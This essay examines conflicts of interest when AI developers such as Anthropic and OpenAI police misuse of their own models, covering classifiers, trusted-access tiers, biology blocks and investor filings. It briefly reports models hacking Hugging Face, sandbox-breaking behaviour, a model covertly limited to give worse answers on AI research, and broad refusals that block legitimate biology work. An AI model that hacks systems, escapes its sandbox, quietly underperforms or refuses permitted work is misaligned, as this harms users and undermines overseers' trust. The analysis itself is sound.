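# Conflicts of interest when AI developers set and enforce their own misuse restrictions

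## What is the conflict of interest when an AI developer polices misuse of its own model?

Companies that build large AI models also set and enforce the misuse restrictions on them. A misuse restriction is any rule or technical barrier meant to stop people from using a model to cause harm, from a clause in the terms of service to a program that blocks questions about viruses. The company chooses which subjects to restrict, whom to exempt and whose account to close. Many of these companies also have a commercial stake in an adjacent sector, an industry whose work the restrictions affect, such as drug discovery, cybersecurity, defence or AI itself. Their safety decisions can therefore raise or lower their own earnings.

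Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one example. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable publicly available model, with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut these blocks by about 85% in the company's own testing. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use Fable 5 for their work. In September, in an interview in NDTV's *Anthropic Sets Up Biology Lab To Ramp Up Its AI Drug Plans*, the company's head of life sciences confirmed that Anthropic does its own laboratory biology and added that it does not compete with firms that bring drugs to market. This puts Anthropic in a position that writers on professional ethics call a conflict of interest, although none of it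 shows that the laboratory had anything to do with the block.

### A conflict is not a bias

The standard account of conflicts of interest comes from the political philosopher Dennis Thompson, who wrote *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) for doctors. He distinguished the primary interest that a professional's judgment is supposed to serve, such as a patient's welfare, from secondary interests such as money. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence judgment about the primary one. *The juggling act of pharmacists in Sweden* applies this definition to pharmacists, who are both health professionals and shop employees. Their position is similar to that of a company that both sells a model and restricts its use.

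The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for American medicine, changed the definition from a tendency to a risk that a secondary interest will sway judgment. It concludes that a conflict exists even if the secondary interest sways nobody. Identifying a conflict therefore accuses no one of bias, which is a fault in a particular decision. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores AI companies on how much they disclose, provides a small example. One team member took a job in October 2025 at Google, which the index scores. The team disclosed this, stated that it had fixed all the scores before he started there, and had a colleague review his contributions. Those steps make sense even if his scoring was never biased.

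For an AI developer, the primary interest is to prevent serious harm while leaving legitimate work possible. The secondary interests are revenue, market share, a high valuation and influence over policy. Even a developer with no commercial interests would have to weigh the medicines its model could speed up against the weapons it could help build. The National Academies would call this a conflict of obligation rather than a conflict of interest, because speeding up medicines and preventing weapons both have a claim to be primary.

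According to *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, a conflict of interest arises for those who make expert judgments on which other people rely. AI developers now meet this condition, because they have publicly committed to preventing large-scale misuse and the public relies on their assessments of models that few outsiders can examine as closely. By contrast, a shop that stops selling fireworks owes nobody an impartial account of its reasons. The concept still fits developers less well than doctors, since executives also owe duties to shareholders, whose returns count here as the secondary interest.

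A developer might also argue, as doctors do, that people should judge its decisions and ignore its finances. The National Academies answer that most people affected cannot judge the decisions, and that those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls, with reasonable arguments on either side.

### Dual use

Close calls are common here because much of the knowledge is dual use, meaning it can help or harm people. Anthropic gives two examples from medicine. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake-venom components that make human blood pressure drop sharply. In cybersecurity, the skills that help defenders find and repair flaws also help attackers find them. Malicious users exploit this overlap by presenting their requests as ordinary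 research.

A developer often can't tell from the text of a question whether to answer it. It has to estimate uplift, meaning how much more a person could achieve with the model than with other available tools, and then decide how much legitimate work to give up for safety. For example, Anthropic said its assessments showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. A secondary interest could bias such an estimate slightly without anyone lying or even noticing.

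### The layers of restriction

Developers stack several restrictions on top of one another, and control over them stays almost entirely inside the company.

An AI developer writes and publishes a usage policy that lists what customers may not do, but how it applies that policy is much harder to see. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found the prohibitions clear and the enforcement obscure. It also raised the possibility that some firms publish such policies as public relations, since a rule places no burden on the company if nobody enforces it.

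Refusal training builds some of the policy into the model by rewarding it for declining certain requests. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says the model should refuse explicitly harmful requests. For dual-use requests, it should give a high-level explanation but leave out step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI consults outside experts and government bodies, but a group of its own senior staff assesses the remaining risk and advises management, and a committee of its board oversees the result. Users can see a refusal and read the published principles behind it, but they have nobody to appeal to, so they rephrase the question or try another company's model.

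The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body to which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI belong, notes that cleverly worded prompts can also get around refusals and further training can undo them. Developers therefore add classifiers, separate programs that scan requests or answers and flag those that look dangerous. At Anthropic, staff write a set of rules, use them to produce examples and train the classifier on those examples. They also build in a safety margin, so the classifier blocks some requests that are very probably harmless (false positives). The company consulted internal and external experts when it changed the boundary between allowed and blocked requests in August, but it decides where that boundary lies. Outsiders can only test the boundary by asking questions, and users whose requests are blocked can send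 feedback.

When a classifier flags a request, the system can refuse it or pass it to a weaker model, which is called fallback. Fallback is better for the user but makes the original model harder to measure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam. The system handed work to an older model in the middle of a task and recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the response, so someone reading only the answers could have credited Fable 5 with another model's work. The evaluators ended up comparing tasks with and without fallback separately.

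Trusted access programmes give vetted people or organisations capabilities that the public does not get. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* states that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, and that Mythos 5.1 is the version with looser safeguards for approved users. In October 2026 Anthropic set up three tiers of access for security work, described in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anthropic decides on applications, and it does so together with the US government for the top tier, which covers systems such as power grids.

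Admission to an access tier greatly affects what a user can do with the model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports Anthropic's own test of Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage cyber challenges, with five attempts at each. With ordinary access, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. In the lowest tier, four attempts succeeded. In the middle tier, which individual researchers cannot currently join, the safeguards blocked nothing and 34 succeeded. The eligibility rules are public, but Anthropic may not disclose who is admitted. It declined to name the new partners when it widened an earlier cyber programme in June, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Expands Access To Powerful Mythos AI Model, India Among New Participants* (2026). A rejected applicant's only obvious recourse is to ask the company again.

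OpenAI combines automated monitoring with human reviewers and may suspend an account for misuse. Companies differ on whether they give the user a reason or allow an appeal. Of 14 developers whose disclosures *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* cites, ten had given some high-level detail about enforcement, eight had disclosed whether they allow appeals, and seven had disclosed whether they give users a justification. Google stated that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Those figures date from 2024 and practice may have changed since, but disclosure in general does not seem to have improved. The average score that Wan and colleagues gave companies for disclosure fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. New questions and newly added companies may explain part of the fall, but some companies did stop publishing information they had previously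 published. Social media companies, by comparison, regularly publish reports on how they enforce their rules.

The last step is a report to the authorities. OpenAI may investigate a user further where it suspects biological misuse and, in egregious cases, notify law enforcement. The company makes that decision too, and it is the least visible one because the user may never hear of it. Although a company can restore an account, it cannot take back information it has given to the police.

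### Which way does the money pull?

People who worry about AI developers policing misuse of their own models usually expect weak restrictions. Palmer, Potter and colleagues argue in *Biosecure-LLM Framework* that a company controlling both the model and its limits is under constant pressure to relax the limits whenever they annoy users or hurt its competitive position. They point out that drug makers do not approve their own drugs. They argue from institutional design, give no measured example of a company changing a restriction for money, and propose an external control system of their own. But the pressure is easy to find. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, it listed safeguards, along with price and data retention, as areas where it was responding to customer feedback. This is weak evidence of anything improper, since a company that cared only about safety would also want fewer false positives,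 but it does show that restrictions are part of what customers are buying.

Competition adds to a developer's incentive to relax its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that one developer's safeguards may become obsolete if others train equally capable models without any. A developer that kept its safeguards would then lose sales while making the world little safer.

Developers also have a commercial incentive to be strict, because strict safeguards can get a product to market sooner. This incentive gets less attention but is at least as relevant to the biology case. Anthropic explains that using a very broad biology classifier let it release Fable 5 weeks or months earlier than waiting for a precise one would have. Biologists had to deal with the false positives, while customers in every other field got the model sooner.

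Strict restrictions can also hold back rivals. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic had secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, the company's own line of business, and dropped the policy after an outcry. The company had estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) objected to a model that silently gives worse answers to slow research that might conflict with its maker's goals. The small percentage doesn't rule out harm to rivals, because serious competitors in AI research are also a tiny share of customers.

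A developer that calls its model dangerous also advertises the model's power. When Anthropic first limited its Mythos model to about 50 partners in April 2026, some critics accused it of overhyping the threat for attention. By early June, it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. ETV Bharat also reports that companies that tested Mythos vouched for its capabilities. A warning can be both accurate and good for business. OpenAI has a stake in the danger too. In the same post that sets out the risks of biological misuse, it predicts that safety and security services "will pencil out for investors" and promises to help accelerate that sector.

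A developer that already pays for elaborate safeguards gains if the law imposes the same costs on its competitors. Palmer and colleagues warn that companies in charge of the rules will shape them to suit their commercial interests. But a developer that sincerely feared rivals without safeguards would lobby for the same law, so it is hard to infer a developer's motive from its lobbying.

### What the law requires in late 2026

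The EU's AI Act imposes the firmest duties. A model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect such models, restrict their sale and fine their makers, as The Next Web (August 2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical incidents to the state.

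These duties mostly don't cover individual requests. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) shows that the compute thresholds in the EU act, a since-revoked US executive order and Britain's non-statutory code all apply to training a model and don't cover its later use. Ansari also found that fifteen of twenty mechanisms for governing models in use already rely on technology in commercial production, so the gap is not due to a lack of technology.

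The US government has intervened more abruptly, using export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for some weeks. Lawfare examines the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). An executive order, also from June 2026, asks developers to show the government their top models before release, but it is formally voluntary.

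Within the general law on contracts, competition and consumer protection, developers decide which biology questions to block, how strictly to set a classifier, whom to admit to a trusted access programme, when to close an account and, for the most part, whether to explain why. California requires a safety framework, but even there the developer sets the risk thresholds.

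## How can a commercial tie move a restriction, and what would reveal it?

A commercial tie can change which restriction suits a developer best even when the danger stays the same. The calculation below shows how, using an invented example with round numbers.

### An invented example

Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests about a dangerous subject, and 10 of them are harmful. The developer can choose between two classifiers. The strict one misses 1 harmful request and blocks 2,000 legitimate ones. The lenient one misses 4 and blocks 300. Society loses 1,000 units for each miss and 1 unit for each wrongful block (a researcher's wasted afternoon, say). Society is better off with the strict classifier, because it loses 1,000 + 2,000 = 3,000 units with that one and 4,000 + 300 = 4,300 with the lenient one.

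The developer's own losses are different, because most of the harm from a miss falls on strangers. Suppose the developer bears only 5% of that harm, or 50 units for each miss, through lawsuits and lost reputation. It also loses 0.5 units for each wrongful block, because some customers leave. It would lose 50 + 1,000 = 1,050 units with the strict filter and 200 + 150 = 350 with the lenient one, so it picks the lenient one.

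Suppose this developer also has a business in the restricted field and gains 0.6 units whenever the filter blocks a rival. If, for simplicity, every wrongly blocked request comes from a rival, each wrongful block leaves the developer 0.1 units better off. The strict filter then costs it 50 − 200 = −150 units, which is a profit, and the lenient one costs 200 − 30 = 170. The developer therefore switches to the strict filter, which is also the best one for society.

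Finally, suppose each miss does half as much harm, 500 units. Society's total loss is then 2,500 units with the strict filter and 2,300 with the lenient one, so the lenient filter is best, but the developer with the tie still picks the strict one.

| Whose costs | Harm per miss | Strict filter | Lenient filter | Cheaper filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,300 | Strict |
| Developer without the tie | 1,000 | 1,050 | 350 | Lenient |
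| Developer with the tie | 1,000 | −150 | 170 | Strict |
| Society | 500 | 2,500 | 2,300 | Lenient |
| Developer without the tie | 500 | 1,025 | 250 | Lenient |
| Developer with the tie | 500 | −175 | 70 | Strict |

A developer with a conflict of interest can therefore make the right choice, as it does when the harm from a miss is 1,000. Someone who saw only that choice could not tell this developer from one that cared only about public safety, because both would pick the strict filter. Their choices differ only when the facts change. If the harm halves, the public-spirited developer relaxes the filter and the tied one doesn't. The developer without the tie doesn't respond to the change either. It picks the lenient filter both times, which is wrong the first time and right the second time by luck.

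The untied developer chooses wrongly because it bears 5% of the harm from misses but 50% of the losses from wrongful blocks. Society should prefer the strict filter once a miss does more than about 567 units of harm, but this developer would prefer it only above about 5,667. If it also bore half of the harm, it would always choose as society would. The 5% is made up, but real developers have a similar gap. Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so once the harm exceeds that amount, the company's share shrinks as the harm grows.

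Assuming that every blocked customer is a rival overstates the tie's usual influence. At 0.6 units per blocked rival, the developer picks the strict filter only if rivals send more than about 69% of the wrongly blocked requests. If rivals send 10%, the developer picks it only if blocking each one is worth more than about 4.1 units. A small stake in a field therefore shouldn't move a restriction that annoys thousands of other customers, unless blocking the few rivals is very valuable to the developer.

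The developer usually has to make its own estimate of the harm per miss. If the best estimate were 500 and the developer sincerely believed 600, it could defend the strict filter in public, and outsiders would have trouble showing it was wrong.

### How an interest sways honest people

Few people who set safety rules would knowingly make a calculation like the one above, but research on medicine and accounting suggests that a commercial tie can influence their decisions even if they don't.

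The largest body of evidence comes from drug trials. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical research. It brought together 75 papers, each comparing manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

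Sponsored studies were 27% more likely than other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%, from 25 papers) and 34% more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (19% to 51%, from 29 papers). Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate quality for the first figure and low quality for the second. They had only four papers on side effects, and the combined result was too imprecise to show much.

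Their findings on method are more relevant to AI. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the usual measures of randomisation, patient follow-up and reporting of planned outcomes. They were 25% more likely to have done well on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Yet in the six papers that compared conclusions with results, the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own results 17% less often. An inspector using a standard checklist would have passed many of these studies and missed whatever was biasing them.

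Companies may pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. That selection alone would produce more favourable results, even if nobody's judgment were biased. This could explain a good part of the 27%, and the pooled comparison can't rule it out. It doesn't explain why conclusions would be more favourable than the results support. The review also can't separate honest error from deliberate choices, such as testing a drug against a weak competitor.

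More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Here too, the gap may arise because public funders prefer to join trials whose outcome is less certain.

Experiments test more directly whether people honestly believe their biased judgments. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) had participants value a company while affiliated with one side of a deal. Their valuations favoured that side, even in private judgments for which the experimenters rewarded accuracy. The researchers inferred that the participants believed their own biased figures. In an earlier paper on auditors, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) had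 argued that accountants who depend on a client for fees drift towards the client's view gradually and mostly without noticing. Real auditors might resist bias better than experimental participants because they have professional licences to lose. A later field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat examined this possibility with working auditors.

If this carries over to AI developers, a safety team's sincerity is weak evidence that its estimates are sound. The parallel is limited, though, because a drug maker nearly always gains from a favourable result, whereas an AI developer's interests can favour a higher or a lower estimate. We therefore need to know what the commercial tie is before we can predict which way an estimate will lean.

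### Six tests for self-interest

Neither the choice of a restriction nor the good faith of the people behind it reveals much, so an outsider has to look at other features. Six questions help to separate caution from commercial advantage:

- Exemption: does the rule bind the developer's own staff, partners and investors?
- Scope: does the rule follow the hazard, or does it follow a market?
- Evidence: can critics check the evidence for the danger?
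- Timing: does the rule change when the developer learns something about the danger, or when it has business to do?
- Narrowness: would a narrower rule protect people as well?
- Cost: did the developer give anything up for the rule?

All six can mislead, in both directions.

If a company's own staff freely use a capability that it calls too dangerous for others, it should explain why. It may have good reasons, since people who test safeguards have to ask forbidden questions, and an employer knows its staff far better than it knows an anonymous customer. Even a rule that applies equally to staff and customers may not restrict staff in practice, because they may use an internal version of the model without the public version's filter.

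Partners are harder to classify because one company can have several roles. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Google and Amazon receive non-voting shares in Anthropic. Both also supply Anthropic's computing power, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that major cloud providers compete with it through their own AI models. An exemption for such a company would favour an investor and supplier while also helping a rival.

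The scope test is whether a rule treats equal hazards equally. A developer's rules would be suspicious if they blocked low-risk work in a field where it competes and allowed riskier work in a field where it sells nothing. But much knowledge is dual use, so a rule that covers growing pathogens will affect vaccine makers even if its author never thought about their market. Tracking the rule over time helps, since the tied developer in the example revealed the influence of its commercial tie by keeping the strict filter after the harm had halved.

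A developer may keep its evidence secret without acting in bad faith. A full account of how a model helps someone make a weapon could itself help someone make one, so the developer may have to withhold the results that would justify its rule. It could still show them to outside experts in confidence. Openness doesn't prove good faith, either. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covered 409 trials, and full protocols, the plans for how a trial will run, were available for 359 of them. About 90% of those 359 trials favoured the sponsor, compared with 84% of the trials without a full protocol, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Data were listed as available to others for only five trials. Critics who see the plan but not the data can check little more than whether a company did what it promised.

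Timing is the easiest sign to notice and probably the easiest to over-interpret. In early September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would at first give the model's strongest cybersecurity capabilities only to trusted testers. It also warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic released updated models meant to refuse fewer legitimate requests. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) contrasted the two moves. A cynic could attribute both to the planned offerings, since strictness reassures investors about liability and leniency reassures them about sales. If opposite decisions look equally suspicious before the same kind of event, their timing is weak evidence of motive. Large AI companies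 also have a launch, a funding round or a big contract in most months, so coincidences are common. A dated internal record of when staff learned of the danger would be much stronger evidence.

In the invented example, the narrowness test reveals the commercial tie better than any examination of the original choice. Suppose someone offers the developer a free third filter that misses only 1 harmful request and blocks only 300 legitimate ones. If each miss does 1,000 units of harm, society's total loss is 1,300 units, far less than with either of the other filters. A developer without the tie adopts the new filter because its own loss falls from 350 units to 200. A developer with the tie refuses because it would lose 20 units with the new filter, whereas it gains 150 from the strict one. That refusal is hard to explain as caution, since the new filter protects just as well as the strict one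 and blocks fewer legitimate requests.

Real developers rarely get such an offer. A precise filter takes time to build, as it did for biology on Fable 5, and the developer may not know whether it works until after release. Critics who point to a narrower rule may be asking for something that didn't exist when the developer had to decide. It is fairer to ask how quickly the developer worked on the narrower rule and whether it used that rule once it was ready.

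The cost of a restriction to a developer is an imperfect sign of sincerity, though people often treat it as the best one because losing sales is harder than making promises. A company can spend money on safety as it does on advertising, expecting to get it back through a better reputation. It can also announce a restriction whose cost falls on its customers. A rule that costs the developer nothing may still be a good rule. A developer that blocks requests no legitimate user ever makes loses no revenue and does nothing wrong.

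The six answers don't add up to a score, because two bad answers may share an innocent cause. For example, a developer that has to keep its evidence secret will often have trouble proving that a narrower rule would fail. The tests are most useful when they lead someone to look for a particular document, such as the results of a comparison between filters.

### What Anthropic told investors about the cost

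Anthropic had to describe its safeguards to investors when it filed its prospectus (Form S-1) with the US securities regulator on 26 October 2026. The filing is mainly relevant to the cost test.

Anthropic's clearest commercial sacrifice in the filing was to pause the main training run of a new model for more than a month to improve its security, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. Anthropic warned investors that such pauses can delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. The purpose was to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and other intellectual property. A thief could misuse the weights but could also sell what Anthropic sells, so a company that cared only about profit might have paused too. Hindustan Times also reports that OpenAI paused some training earlier in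 the year, after its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Anthropic's refusal to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons is a better example of a restriction that costs sales. President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed federal agencies to stop using the models. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's warning of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its safety positions. A commercial motive for this restriction is difficult to see, unless a reputation for principle wins more customers than it loses.

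Weak safeguards also cost money. Anthropic told investors that it may discover a model's capabilities only after release and then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. It also warned that a serious incident with any company's advanced model could bring public backlash and regulation that hurt its own business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic therefore bears some of the risk from its rivals' failures, which gives it a financial reason to want strict rules for everybody, including itself.

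These warnings should be discounted somewhat, because companies list everything that could go wrong partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. A warning that a cost "could" arise doesn't show that anybody has paid it. But Anthropic also admitted, according to NDTV Profit, that it could not guarantee it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict, and it had little reason to invent that. It regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and commercial interests have the most room to influence decisions like these.

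Some critics accuse Anthropic of hyping the danger. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants investors to see a fairly normal company. Both complaints could be right, since a company may stress different things to different audiences. A useful check on any developer is therefore to compare what it tells the public about a restriction with what it tells investors. If it presented a restriction to the public as a painful necessity and to shareholders as a competitive advantage, that would be more revealing than anything in the timing.

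#### Who can accept the cost?

A safeguard that loses money depends on someone with the power to insist on it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, generally chooses a majority of the board. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

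A standard remedy for a conflict of interest is to have people without a financial stake oversee those with one, but this works only for decisions that reach the overseers. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and a senior safety officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate, as Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. The board and the trust must also approve when the company relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the risk that other companies' models already create. This check is sensible because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument tempting, but it covers only whole models and plans. Management would presumably still decide whether to change a classifier's boundary or close one customer's account.

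Outside shareholders can do little to enforce the arrangement. To sue under the trust agreement, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of a defined set of voting shares for a year and must keep them throughout the case. Sharma proposes that boards test their commitment by working out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve any launch. If the company could not survive the delay, it can't afford to use delay as a safeguard.

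Anthropic would probably pass this test. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that it owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years. Spread evenly over seven years, that is about $16 billion a quarter, so the cash would cover about eight quarters of these bills even if all sales stopped. Mowshowitz's own estimate of its computing commitments is higher, roughly $800 billion, and the cash would still cover more than four quarters of that. The payments won't be even and the company has other expenses, but it could keep selling existing models while a launch was delayed. Lack of cash is therefore a poor excuse for skipping a safeguard. Fear of falling behind competitors is a stronger pressure, which cash doesn't remove.

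On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its next model slipped six weeks to January, and more than 100 employees moved to safety work, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked Congress for rules on AI. Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, so even a short delay by Anthropic alone went further than he expected.

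The pause does well on cost, since six weeks without a new flagship model is expensive in this market. Its timing is ambiguous because it came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November (Associated Press, November 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). The company may have waited until it had the investors' money, or it may have accepted a risk to its new share price that a more cautious company would have avoided. On exemption, a pause in general release does not by itself stop Anthropic's own staff from using the model. The evidence test will be easier to apply in January, when Anthropic can publish what it found and fixed during the extra six weeks.

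## Biology: what changes when the company restricting research also does the research?

Anthropic does biological research with models that most biologists can't use for their own research. The restriction may be a sensible precaution that happens to help the company, and enough information has become public since June 2026 to check some of this.

### What Anthropic has at stake

Anthropic confirmed that it bought the startup Coefficient Bio, which will help it build tools for drug development. The price was about $400 million in stock, according to media reports, but Anthropic would not comment on it. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the Swiss drug maker Novartis, sits on Anthropic's board. The company has a wet laboratory, used for physical experiments, in the San Francisco Bay Area. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, its head of life sciences, said the field was already one of the company's biggest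 investments by headcount and resources. Most of these facts come from a September 2026 Reuters report carried by Business Standard.

Anthropic also sells software to biologists. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) introduced an app that combines the tools researchers use most. Buntz (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now* that the app connects to more than 60 scientific databases and that one part of it checks the citations and calculations of the other parts. At the launch in June, an executive who sells to life-science companies said that Claude could now run their research, not just help with it.

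At the same event, Kauderer-Abrams said Anthropic would do preclinical work, the stage before human testing, in areas that drug companies don't find financially attractive. By September the company had not named any disease or molecule it was working on, according to Arab 48's *أنثروبيك" تنقل الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى "التجارب البيولوجيّة* (2026). A spokesperson told Reuters that the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery and declined to elaborate.

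Anthropic's customers include Roche's Genentech, Bristol Myers Squibb and Novo Nordisk. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* also quotes executives at AstraZeneca and Genmab. These customers give the company a reason to loosen its biology restrictions, while its own drug programmes give it a reason to keep them. The first reason should be much stronger for now, because Anthropic already earns money from drug makers, whereas its own programmes have no product and may never have one, since most drugs fail in trials. In the invented example, the developer profited from a strict filter only if rivals sent most of the wrongly blocked requests. But judging by what Anthropic later unblocked, many of the people whose requests Fable 5 blocked in June were patients and students.

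Narasimhan's seat on the board is a separate tie. Novartis could gain from early access to a restricted model, and it is also a partner of Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company owned by Anthropic's rival Alphabet. Directors normally leave the room when the board discusses a matter in which they have a conflict of interest. That works for a contract with Novartis, but less well for a rule on how all drug companies get access, because his knowledge of the industry is presumably one reason he is on the board.

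### From a near-total block to vetted access

Before Fable 5, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. At the June launch, it sent most biology questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It said it did this because it was concerned that well-resourced attackers would seek help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks.

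Its main example was a test on adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic's Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, did better than specialised protein models despite not being trained for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. But the virus in the test is simple, and shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. So although the test is good evidence that the skill is dual use, it is weak evidence of how much the models would help an attacker.

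The block annoyed people partly because of how Anthropic had advertised the model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that the company promoted Fable 5 for drug discovery, and that a backlash followed when AI researchers learned it would reroute biology questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users complained that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

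The August update mostly helped medical staff and people with everyday questions about health and biology. Anthropic still blocked professional research, so a drug developer could have seen no change at work despite the 85% cut in blocks.

Professionals had to wait for a trusted access programme. In June, Anthropic promised that some biomedical researchers and companies could join one "in the coming weeks". In August, it said it was setting up the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it said Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards, was available only to a set of US organisations, which it didn't name. The programme, called the Life Sciences Verification Program, covers drug discovery, biological research, clinical development and manufacturing, according to Arab 48.

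By November the programme had expanded, and organisations doing biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The public version, Fable 5.2, also became less strict, though it still blocked most biology research. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that it blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. If people asked similar questions throughout, about 9% of the blocks from June would remain (0.15 × 0.6).

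Without the names of those given access, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's commercial partners got it first. Novo Nordisk announced in September that it would test Claude and Claude Science in its research and development, but this doesn't mean it got access to Mythos. Anthropic may have security reasons for keeping the list private, since thieves could use it to find people with access to a dangerous capability. The company could still publish how many applicants it accepts and rejects, how long they wait, and how many of those accepted were already customers.

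### Drug design inside the company

When Anthropic announced in June that it was blocking biology for the public, it also described its own work in the field. Its protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. One study had produced strong candidates for drug design for nine of 14 target proteins, and the company was investigating those candidates. At the time, outside biologists had no access to Mythos 5 for such work.

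In August Anthropic published a larger experiment in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), where it also acknowledged that its most capable model blocked life-science research. The experiment tested whether Claude could design minibinders, small proteins that latch tightly onto a target protein. Many medicines work by binding to a target in this way. Staff gave Claude a long prompt, papers on protein design, publicly available design software and computing time. Claude then chose where on each target to bind, generated candidates and picked the best, with no further scientific guidance. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins.

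Claude produced 354 working binders from 1,320 designs and succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. Anthropic compared Claude's success rates with the 10 to 15% typical in the field. Against RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, 40% of the restricted model's designs worked, compared with 3.7% of entries in an earlier public competition.

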